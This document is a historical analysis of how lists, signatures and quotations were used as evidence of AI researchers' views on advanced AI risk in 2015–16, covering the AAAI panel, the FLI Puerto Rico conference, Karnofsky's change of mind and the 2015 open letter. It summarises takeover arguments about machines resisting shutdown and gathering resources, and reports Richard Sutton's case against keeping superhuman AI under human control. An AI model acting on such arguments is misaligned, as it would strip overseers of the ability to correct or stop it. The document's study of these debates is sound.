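# Lists, signatures and quotations as evidence of what AI researchers believed about advanced AI risk, 2015 to 2016

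## The dispute over whether AI researchers were worried

In 2014 and early 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates all said publicly that artificial intelligence might one day endanger the human race. Journalists pointed out that none of the three did AI research, and people also began to argue about whether those who build AI shared the fear. Both sides soon had lists of names to support their case.

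The warnings concerned superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual task. The idea in this form comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the 1990s, he included general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such a system must beat the best human brains, so a chess computer would not qualify.

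Bostrom also introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of him, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that kills millions but from which humanity recovers does not count.

### The warnings and the reply

Bostrom gave the worry its fullest statement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a New York Times best-seller. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the argument step by step. A machine that became good at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same again. The statistician I. J. Good had named this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. High intelligence can also go with almost any final goal; a machine as bright as Einstein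 could in principle have counting blades of grass as its only goal. Whatever the goal, a machine will usually reach it more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources. So a superintelligent machine with a carelessly specified goal might ruin humanity while pursuing it, without any malice. Bostrom thought that catastrophe was likely unless designers took great care, and that nobody yet knew what that care should involve.

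Each step has its doubters. Brundage quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who suspected that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. In that case, more computing power would not make AI enormously more intelligent, and the intelligence explosion would stall.

The best-known early warning, *Stephen Hawking*, appeared in The Independent in May 2014. Although the headline names only Hawking, he wrote the article with two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook. An AI researcher was therefore among those raising the alarm from the start. Russell's views cannot be assumed typical of his profession, however, because he, Hawking and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge,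 2014). The four wrote that AI might turn out to be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, complained that few people were studying the matter, and urged readers only to ask what could be done now.

Musk was blunter. On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", which Pasick (2014) paraphrased in the headline *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In October, when an audience member at MIT asked him about AI, Musk said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) included the threat but omitted that he was guessing.

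In December, Hawking spoke again, telling the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster while people evolve slowly (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). In a Reddit question session in January 2015, Gates said he expected machines first to take over many jobs without being superintelligent, and to become a concern a few decades after that. He also said he could not understand why some people were unconcerned (BBC, *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat*). In an interview a week earlier, excerpted in the LessWrong post *Bill Gates*, he called the problem of powerful AI with conflicting goals well worth study, and added that he did not want anyone to stop or slow the technology because of it.

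Two days after Gates's remarks, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) declared that "genuine" AI researchers did not expect superintelligence to sneak up on them. Sherman (2015) made a similar argument in Fortune's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. Gates also faced disagreement within Microsoft. Eric Horvitz, who ran the company's main research lab, had just said of the prospect that people would lose control of certain kinds of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen" (BBC, *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*). In November, Khatchadourian wrote that the people who say AI is not a problem tend to work in AI.

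### Why the experts' opinion mattered

Very few readers could test Bostrom's argument, because the event at its center had never happened. Khatchadourian observed that, as of 2015, no programmer had written code that could substantially improve itself. When people cannot assess an argument themselves, they judge it by who makes it, so readers wanted to know whose views to consider.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander complained in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that the standard for a credible witness had moved. Around 2007, he wrote, people who raised AI risk were usually told to come back when someone other than internet cranks believed in it. Once Hawking, Musk and Gates believed in it, the response became that no real expert in the field did. His complaint is partly fair, but asking for experts in the field is the better standard, since fame in cosmology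 or the software business is poor evidence of knowing anything about machine learning.

A writer for the economics site Econlib, who claimed to know nothing about AI, observed that journalists could produce a long list of very clever people who were unworried about AI and another of very clever people who saw an existential threat. In economics, the writer said, such a split means that nobody knows the answer, and if the same was true of AI, that was itself alarming. The writer then named Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom, none of whom was an AI researcher, as some of the "experts" whom optimists would have to persuade.

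Another question was how much weight AI researchers' opinions should carry. Luke Muehlhauser argued in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014 that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems and have no special skill at long-range forecasting. He had an interest in the matter because he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Someone who trains image classifiers knows a great deal about what such programs cannot yet do. That knowledge helps in estimating how far off human-level AI is, but helps much less in predicting how a machine smarter than its makers would behave.

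### Five claims

People used "worried about AI" for at least five different claims, and much of the dispute came from conflating them.

- The research claim: research on making AI reliable and beneficial is worth doing now.
- The control claim: possible loss of human control over much more capable AI deserves some research now.
- The danger claim: there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.
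- The takeover claim: a superhuman AI system could gain power that people could not take back.
- The timing claim: human-level AI is likely within a few decades.

These claims cannot be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. The takeover claim concerns what could happen and the danger claim concerns how likely a catastrophe is, so a person may grant that a takeover is possible and still think the chance negligible. A catastrophe also need not involve a takeover, since people could do terrible things with an obedient machine. The control claim can hold even if the probability of catastrophe is small, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

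The timing claim is separate from any claim about danger. Muehlhauser reported that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but wanted work on safety to begin anyway because they thought it would take decades. By contrast, Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that full AI would come within the next few decades and that he was betting it would be a force for good, though he admitted that nobody could quite know. So a critic who shows that today's robots can barely open a door has addressed the timing claim but not the control claim. Brundage thought that many of the newspaper rebuttals of Musk and Gates confused the two.

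Suppose a researcher called Ruth builds vision systems for cars. She accepts the research claim because she thinks her field tests its products badly, and she would like far more work on reliability. She also accepts the control claim, since she would be glad if a few colleagues studied how people might keep control of machines much more capable than today's, a problem she cannot rule out. But she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand, believes people could always cut the power, and does not expect human-level AI for two centuries. She would say no to a reporter who asked whether superintelligence worries her, and yes to a campaigner who asked her to support research on keeping AI under control. Each could then add her to a list without misquoting her.

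Real people held views much like hers. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" in a January 2015 essay. He also listed nearer dangers, such as trading programs that crash the economy, and welcomed a discussion of how to make AI robust and beneficial (Littman, 2015).

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

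AI researchers had already made one organised attempt to state their views. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Horvitz, then the society's president, co-chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members including the chairs, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni. After months of email and telephone discussion, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975.

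The society asked the panel to consider when AI might reach or pass human abilities, and to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". It also asked the panel to consider whether the field needed guidelines for research, or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do.

The co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published their findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (a popular name for the upheaval such an explosion would bring) and large-scale loss of control. The group that dealt with these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Yet panelists shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems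 behave would be valuable, to minimise surprises. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and find out how likely one was.

Of the five claims, the panel plainly supported the research claim and leaned against the danger and takeover claims. Its position on the control claim is less clear, because the shared recommendation covers complex systems in general and only "some panelists" asked for work on an intelligence explosion itself. The co-chairs gave no date for human-level AI, though they remarked that AI scientists openly found progress somewhat disappointing.

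This is better evidence about expert opinion than any magazine's telephone interviews, but it is still two people's summary of a discussion among 25, with no vote and no probabilities. The word "overall" obscures some real disagreement. Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009) reports David McAllester, who chaired the group on pace and control, as saying that computers would definitely outthink people eventually, and might do so within a couple of decades. He later told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty "that we are safe for fifty years". The document was also provisional. The co-chairs said that a final report had yet to appear, and the text was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) when Springer reprinted it in a 2012 book.

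The press had meanwhile got the story backwards. The front-page New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) described scientists as worried a month before the co-chairs published their sceptical summary. Six years later, headlines usually described scientists as unworried.

In his slide talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, who had co-chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalled that in 2009 his colleagues had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, chiefly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. The change he described was mostly about timing. He said more researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, but they had reached no consensus on what to do about it. In January 2015, Horvitz was telling interviewers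 that loss of control would not happen.

Nobody reconvened the panel to find out how much opinion had changed. People who argued that AI researchers took the risk seriously relied on three other kinds of evidence. The first was attendance at a closed conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit with ties to MIT, organised. The second was the signatures on an open letter that FLI published the same month, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". The third was quotation lists, in which a compiler selected statements by named researchers to show what experts think. Sceptics also had quotation lists.

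## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI gathered about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It was the institute's first conference, a year after its founding. FLI admitted no journalists and kept the discussions confidential, so outsiders have had to judge the meeting from a programme, a guest list, some slides and what a few participants wrote or said afterwards.

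### Organisers and rules

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the conference's goal was to identify research that would help people get the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". The statement of purpose did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

Nine of the 11 members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI. They included Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig; Horvitz and Selman of the AAAI panel; and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. People in the field therefore largely organised the scientific side of the event, but the money came from outside. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supported the conference along with FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which he had co-founded.

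The conference was by invitation, and CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, called it a "private conference". A note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, describes its writer as an "invited participant" and mentions that the open letter circulated at the meeting.

FLI said that "Chatham House Rules" applied. The usual rule lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else was there. FLI went further by promising that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without permission, even anonymously. But it later published the participants' names and a group photograph, which the usual rule forbids.

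After an opening morning of overviews, the programme had a three-hour session on each of four subjects: the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the intelligence explosion, and the law and ethics of autonomous systems. Sessions usually had a few 20-minute talks and then a panel. The session on the intelligence explosion, subtitled "science or fiction?", covered the likely outcomes if an explosion happened and whether people could contain the resulting machine. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks. The panelists were Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had predicted a "technological singularity" in a 1993 essay.

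Only three of those eight, Selman, Legg and Shanahan, were AI researchers by trade. Someone could also have gone to San Juan mainly to discuss unemployment or liability for self-driving car accidents. Attendance alone therefore doesn't show that a person accepted any of the five claims, even the research claim.

### Who was there

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) is a booklet with biographies of 77 participants. The count below puts each person in one group, based on the work described in their biography. Founders and staff of existential-risk institutes are counted with the institutes even if they also have a university post. Students count as researchers. Company founders and managers count as AI researchers only if they appear to do AI research themselves.

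| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers | 18 | Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell, Richard Sutton |
| Company AI researchers | 9 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever |
| Founders and staff of existential-risk institutes | 18 | Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Others | 32 | economists, lawyers, philosophers, investors, executives |

By this rule 27 of the 77, just over a third, were AI researchers. The count includes some arguable cases, such as Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, and Paul Christiano, then a student of theoretical computer science. It leaves out others, such as Vinge and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind but was not a researcher. The total could range from the low twenties to the low thirties, depending on how the doubtful cases are counted.

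The academics included some of the most senior people in the field. Dietterich was president of AAAI, Francesca Rossi was president of the other main international AI society, and Mitchell had founded the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. But the participants were far from a cross-section of AI. Existential-risk institutes had two people there for every three AI researchers, and Tallinn gave money to several of those institutes. Six of the nine company researchers worked for Google, as did at least five other participants, including its general counsel. Nobody in the booklet worked for Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu, though *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015) listed all three with Google among the companies then hiring AI researchers.

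*2015* (Conn 2015), FLI's summary of the year, described the participants as "about 80 top AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics". That is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think that all 80 were top AI researchers.

The booklet has no biography for seven of the 79 people named in the caption to the group photograph, including the writer Sam Harris and JB Straubel of Tesla. Five people with biographies are missing from the photograph. Together the two sources name 84 people, which fits the reports of about 80 attendees.

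Neither source includes Andrew Ng of Baidu, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, or Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are also missing. They and LeCun were the best-known pioneers of deep learning, the method behind the recent progress in recognising speech and images. Sutskever, a deep learning expert and former student of Hinton, did attend. Horvitz and Norvig are also absent from both sources, although they were on the organising committee. Of the AAAI panel members already named, Mitchell and Selman went to Puerto Rico, while Horvitz, Ng, Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun apparently did not.

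These absences can't be taken as refusals, because FLI did not publish a list of the people it invited. Horvitz plainly had no objection to the meeting, since he helped to organise it. That April he went on the American radio programme *Science Friday* with Russell and Tegmark. Galef (2015) reported in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* that he said accounts of disagreement were overblown. LeCun, Etzioni and Bengio all joined a panel at FLI's next large AI conference, according to its programme (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Still, anyone who wanted to hear the strongest objections to Bostrom would have wanted several of these people at the 2015 meeting.

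### What is public from the talks

FLI posted slides for 13 of the 17 scheduled talks. The other four talks were by Musk, two lawyers, and Hassabis, who spoke about creating human-level AI. Only six of the 27 AI researchers have slides from the meeting online. There is no public transcript of the panels or the breakout sessions on the beach.

Selman's slides described a change of sentiment since the AAAI panel. More surprising are the slides of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he gave a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never come. He told his audience to take the possibility into account in their career plans. He reasoned that if people are biological machines, someone will eventually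 work out how they function and improve on the design. He doubted that anyone could forbid it, because there was "too much value, too many independent actors".

At least one of Sutton's forecasts was too cautious. He extended the trend in computer Go to predict a machine world champion in 2025, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

Sutton then criticized some of his audience. Many had come to Puerto Rico worried about how to keep a superhuman machine under human control, which he called the "enslavement problem". He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He argued that slavery sets the two sides against each other and fails in the long run, sometimes spectacularly. "Nevertheless, many here are trying to make slavery work", he wrote, and anyone who builds superintelligent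 slaves will end up with superintelligent adversaries. He wanted people to share power instead, under laws and customs that would let humans and AIs compete and cooperate. He thought ordinary humans would inevitably matter less, and his first piece of advice was "Lose your sense of entitlement".

Sutton is hard to place on either side of a list. He accepted the timing claim outright. He came close to the takeover claim, because he expected machines to become much more powerful than people and not all to be under human control, but he thought people should accept this. He rejected an assumption behind most work on the control claim, that people ought to stay in charge. A compiler could make him sound just like Bostrom by quoting his dates and his remark about adversaries.

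Other participants had different worries. In the Josef Korbel School's *Korbel Professor Attends Innovative Conference on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the ethicist Heather Roff Perkins said her job at the meeting was to describe existing autonomous weapons and those the US Defense Department wanted in the next 20 or 30 years. Two systems then in use, Israel's Iron Dome and the American Aegis, could select and attack targets, but a human could always override them. She feared weapons that no human could stop, and wanted the United Nations to prohibit them. She thought the conference had succeeded because academics and AI developers, who might not otherwise have talked to each other, "saw one another's concerns".

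### Candour and secrecy

There was good reason to keep the discussions confidential. Karnofsky, whose account comes below, had gathered from friends in the field that some AI researchers avoided the subject because they were afraid of looking unserious. A professor with that fear may admit to some worry in private. The rule also protected doubters. Musk was about to give FLI $10 million for research grants, which he announced at the end of the conference, and a scientist who thought Musk's fears were silly might prefer not to say so in print.

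But this kind of confidentiality also makes later reports nearly impossible to check. Suppose a participant comes home and says that senior people in AI are privately taking the danger seriously. A listener cannot find out who they are, whether there were four or 20, or which claim they took seriously, which might have been only that software needs better testing. Because the report names nobody, nobody can come forward to say that it misrepresents their view. Its value depends on the judgement of the person making it, and many participants had come because they already thought the subject important.

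Public statements before 2015 probably still understated researchers' private concern, because the topic was embarrassing. A reader who was not in San Juan cannot tell by how much.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

The best account of someone drawing a conclusion from the conference comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led the Open Philanthropy Project, which recommends large grants. In September 2016, he summarised how his views had changed in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). He gave a fuller account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

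He first heard the arguments in 2007, from people connected with the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted many of them. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle, and he saw no reason to assume that its goals would match human ones. But he felt unqualified to judge whether MIRI's ideas were important, and gave most weight to the fact that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them.

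At the time, he assumed that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community really understands it. MIRI did not look like that community to him, so he reasoned that the experts must be elsewhere, presumably in computer science. If they said nothing, he thought the most likely reason was that they had strong counterarguments and could not be bothered to write them down.

By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the main counterargument. MIRI imagined future AI as an "agent", a system that pursues goals by acting on the world. He thought it might instead be a "tool", more like a map program that proposes a route and leaves the driving to a person. His friends in technical jobs often found this idea intuitive, and he published a long critique of MIRI that relied partly on it.

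He began to have doubts in 2013, after moving to San Francisco and meeting more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject or wary of it, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing the danger. In early 2014 he and his colleagues began a formal investigation, which included conversations with Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich, who all later attended the Puerto Rico conference. By June he guessed that the experts' inaction did not come from "justified confidence that action is not needed now".

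Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's book before it came out, found it close to what MIRI had been saying for years, and would have bet that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted a great deal of favourable attention, and Russell publicly agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky read the published criticisms and found none of them compelling. None of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which makes it unlikely that those colleagues had worked out a refutation long ago.

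Karnofsky and his colleagues paused their investigation when they learned of the Puerto Rico conference, and sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford machine learning student who was one of the project's scientific advisers. Early in 2015, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and cited the letter that followed it as fairly clear evidence that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks worth studying. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote more cautiously that the letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but that what he knew, including his colleagues' reports from the conference in San Juan, had "falsified" his guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments.

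He called this the most important cause of his change of mind. Other causes were that he had learned more about reinforcement learning, which made him think agents might be easier to build than tools, and that he had come to think better of MIRI as an organisation. As a result, Open Philanthropy joined Musk in paying for FLI's first round of grants, about $7 million for 37 research teams.

### How good the inference was

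Karnofsky tested a specific hypothesis, that experts had strong arguments they had not published, by looking for those arguments in several places. This was a better method than counting famous names. How much the conference should have changed his view depends on how likely experts were to share such arguments there if they had them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that he initially saw a 50 per cent chance that strong hidden counterarguments existed. If a meeting like this had an 80 per cent chance of revealing any that existed, hearing none should have cut his estimate to about 17 per cent. If the chance was only 30 per cent, because the people who held them were mostly elsewhere, his estimate should have fallen only to about 41 per cent. Given who was missing from San Juan, the second case cannot be ruled out, and "falsified" is too strong a word for either.

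In Karnofsky's favour, critics could make their case without being invited to the conference. After Bostrom's book appeared, Edge.org ran a discussion called "The Myth of AI", and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described the objections there as broadly representative of those its staff had seen. The staff had read the objections and were unconvinced. The conference was therefore one piece of evidence among several, and the absence of LeCun and Etzioni matters less than if it had been the only one. But Karnofsky was now judging for himself that the objections were weak, whereas in 2007 he had deferred to experts because he felt unable to judge. He had since studied the question for years and may well have been right. Still, anyone who adopts his conclusion is trusting his assessment of the arguments, and learns little from it about what AI researchers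 believed.

A more basic difficulty is that people can disagree with an argument they cannot rebut. Ruth, the imaginary engineer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand, might have sat through all of Bostrom's talk without finding a faulty step. She would probably have kept the same estimate, because she thinks long chains of reasoning about unbuilt machines tend to go wrong somewhere. Karnofsky's conclusion was about the quality of such people's reasons, but it is easily mistaken for a claim that they agreed with Bostrom.

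The same Open Philanthropy report contains a less persuasive argument about the letter. Its staff were unsure whether the signers meant to support research on loss of control. They wrote that such support would be a reason to take the problem more seriously, but that its absence would also be concerning because it would mean well-placed people were failing to examine the question. An argument that reaches the same conclusion either way looks suspicious, unless some third outcome would have been reassuring, such as experts signing and then publishing their reasons for thinking control would be easy. But a busy researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense had little reason to attach a disclaimer to a broadly worded letter, so the lack of disclaimers proves very little.

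By early 2015 Karnofsky had given up his initial assumption. He now thought that no academic field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. This is a good reason to stop treating AI researchers' silence as evidence against the danger, and it applies equally to their support. If many of them first encountered the arguments in 2014, then whatever they said or signed a few months later was a first reaction and should be weighed as one.

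## The 2015 open letter and what its signers endorsed

FLI published its open letter on 11 January 2015, six days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. Several people who had not attended the conference signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni. The signers therefore represent senior AI researchers much better than the conference guests did.

The signers also disagreed with one another. Stuart Russell and Shane Legg of DeepMind both thought superintelligence could be disastrous. LeCun and Etzioni also signed, but they thought such fears far-fetched, and Etzioni argued in a 2016 article that most experts agreed with him. The signatures can therefore only show support for something all four could accept.

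### The four paragraphs

The letter, which is still online as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has four paragraphs and about 450 words. It opens by recounting that AI researchers had concentrated for about 20 years on systems that perceive and act in some environment, and had recently succeeded at tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation. Small improvements were now worth large sums of money, which attracted more investment. The rest of the letter consists of assertions that can be compared with the five claims.

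| What the signers asserted | Which claim it supports |
|---|---|
| AI research is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more | None; the timing claim needs human-level AI and a rough date |
| The benefits could be huge, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty | None |
| It is important to research how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" | The research claim |
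| The field should work on AI's benefit to society as well as its capabilities | The research claim |
| More research should aim to make "increasingly capable" systems robust and beneficial | The research claim |
| "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do" | The research claim, and on one reading the control claim |
| There are concrete research directions that people can pursue today | The research claim |

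The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "threat" or "safety", and "control" occurs only in "control theory", a branch of engineering. Its most negative phrase is "potential pitfalls", and it gives no example of one.

Only the sentence about AI systems doing what we want might express the control claim. A reader of Bostrom would recognise his central problem in it, which is how to give a very powerful machine goals that its makers will not regret, but a programmer who builds spam filters would apply it to spam filters. Almost nobody holds the opposite view, so we learn very little from a signer's agreement with it. Richard Sutton, who had told the conference that people should stop trying to keep superhuman machines under control, might have objected to it. He is not among the 86 people whom FLI lists as prominent signers,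 though that does not prove he refused to sign.

The letter mentions long-term questions only by citing the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as an earlier project with similar motives. That panel's co-chairs had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Ruth, the imaginary engineer who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely, could have signed all four paragraphs without changing her mind.

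### The attached document

The letter linked to a longer document that does discuss superintelligence, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It contains eight pages of examples of useful research. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark was FLI's president. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark credited about 20 other people with contributions or comments, including Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Hassabis.

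"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," the document attached to the letter, begins with short-term topics such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then divides technical work on reliable AI into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Validity means making sure that the specification is the right one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible might keep dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Security means preventing people from tampering with the system. Control means that people can still correct a system after it starts running, or in the document's words, "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

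Russell and his co-authors then spent about three pages applying the same four problems to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They included Bostrom's worries, among them that a machine might resist shutdown and gather resources because both would help it complete its task. They proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction, and on "containers" for machines that nobody yet knew how to control. They also suggested studying whether an intelligence explosion could happen, and quoted both the AAAI panel's scepticism and a 2014 paper in which Horvitz asked whether superintelligences that threaten humanity were possible.

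They argued that some research was justified now if the chance of building such machines in the foreseeable future was more than negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They thought few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible, given how badly experts had predicted other technologies. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

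The insurance comparison leaves out a step. A householder insures against a fire, but the chance discussed here was that researchers would build human-level AI. Someone could expect human-level AI within 20 years and still think it would be easy to control, so the control claim also requires some reason to think control might fail. The document gives one later, in the passages about shutdown and resources, but introduces it with "It has been argued that".

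The document contains a hedged form of the control claim. It gives no probability of catastrophe, so it does not contain the danger claim. The takeover claim appears only as a research question. On timing, it reports that researchers' estimates "vary widely".

### Whether a signature covered the document

On a literal reading, signers endorsed the research priorities document. The letter presents it as a collection of examples of research that can make AI more useful to society, so anyone who signed agreed, strictly speaking, that research on shutdown can help. AI Magazine, the journal of AAAI, later printed a revised version of the document as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which describes the letter's signatures as "in support of the research priorities outlined here".

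But people who sign a letter do not usually mean to endorse every item in a document attached to it. A doctor who signs a call for more medical research, with a list of 50 diseases attached, has not declared that each disease deserves money. The long-term items were also easy for a doubter to accept. Russell and his co-authors wrote that new work could "extend or critique" the approaches of groups such as MIRI, and a researcher who thought MIRI was talking nonsense might have welcomed a critique.

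The document also changed after people had signed, so nobody who signed on the first day can have approved the exact wording of either the January version or the revised one. The January version is dated 23 January, 12 days after the letter's release. The revised version adds that Rutherford had spoken less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and it closes with a new paragraph rejecting the label "anti-AI".

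Many readers confused the letter with the document. An Agence France-Presse story, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), listed losing control of AI among the concerns "raised in the letter", though only the document raises it. The University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015), a notice about two of its professors who had signed the letter, quoted the letter's last sentence as the conclusion of the document.

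A signature is therefore good evidence that someone accepted the research claim but weak evidence that they accepted the control claim. On control, it shows only that the signer did not mind appearing above a list that included loss of control. Even that was a change, because some AI researchers had avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. Now the heads of several leading laboratories had signed a letter that linked to papers by MIRI. Their signatures show that the topic had become respectable, but not that worry about it had become common.

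### Counting the signatures

On the day of the letter's release, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that over 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed. That description was already too narrow, since CSER named Hawking and Musk among the signers a few lines later.

Three days later, the University of Washington put the number in the hundreds. Tilli's Slate article, *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), put it at more than 6,000 by March. AI Magazine printed the letter in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the editor put the number at nearly 7,000. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave "over 8,000" in the copy of their article posted in February 2016. In 2026 the counter on FLI's page stood at 11,251, although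 the text further down still read "over 8,000". More than half of the 11,251 signatures therefore arrived in the first two months.

Most of these people were not AI researchers. AI Magazine's editor noted that signers described themselves as computer scientists, but also as journalists, artists, futurists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. Anyone could sign, and the letter spread far beyond universities. On LessWrong, a discussion forum where many members worry about AI, a reader of the post *Research priorities for artificial intelligence* reported that a popular science page with almost 20 million Facebook followers had shared the news. Another wondered whether members should sign in large numbers, or avoid looking like "a giant LW puppy jumping up and down while barking loudly" when serious people had begun to pay attention. A third replied that forum members would not stand out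 among the other signers anyway.

According to its website in 2026, the Future of Life Institute confirms each signer's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It marks a signature as "verified" only after an extra step, such as contacting the person directly or finding a public statement in which they say they signed. These checks can catch someone impersonating a well-known signer such as Stephen Hawking, but they can't establish that a signer who calls himself a computer scientist works on AI, or that he opened the attached document.

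The 86 prominent signers are more informative than the total. Judging by the job descriptions beside their names, roughly 50 of them did AI research, a much higher share than among the conference guests. Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who had both sat on the AAAI panel, are not on the list. AI Magazine's online record, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, names the first ten signers as the letter's authors, so Legg, who was seventh on the list, is credited as an author and LeCun, who was eleventh, is not.

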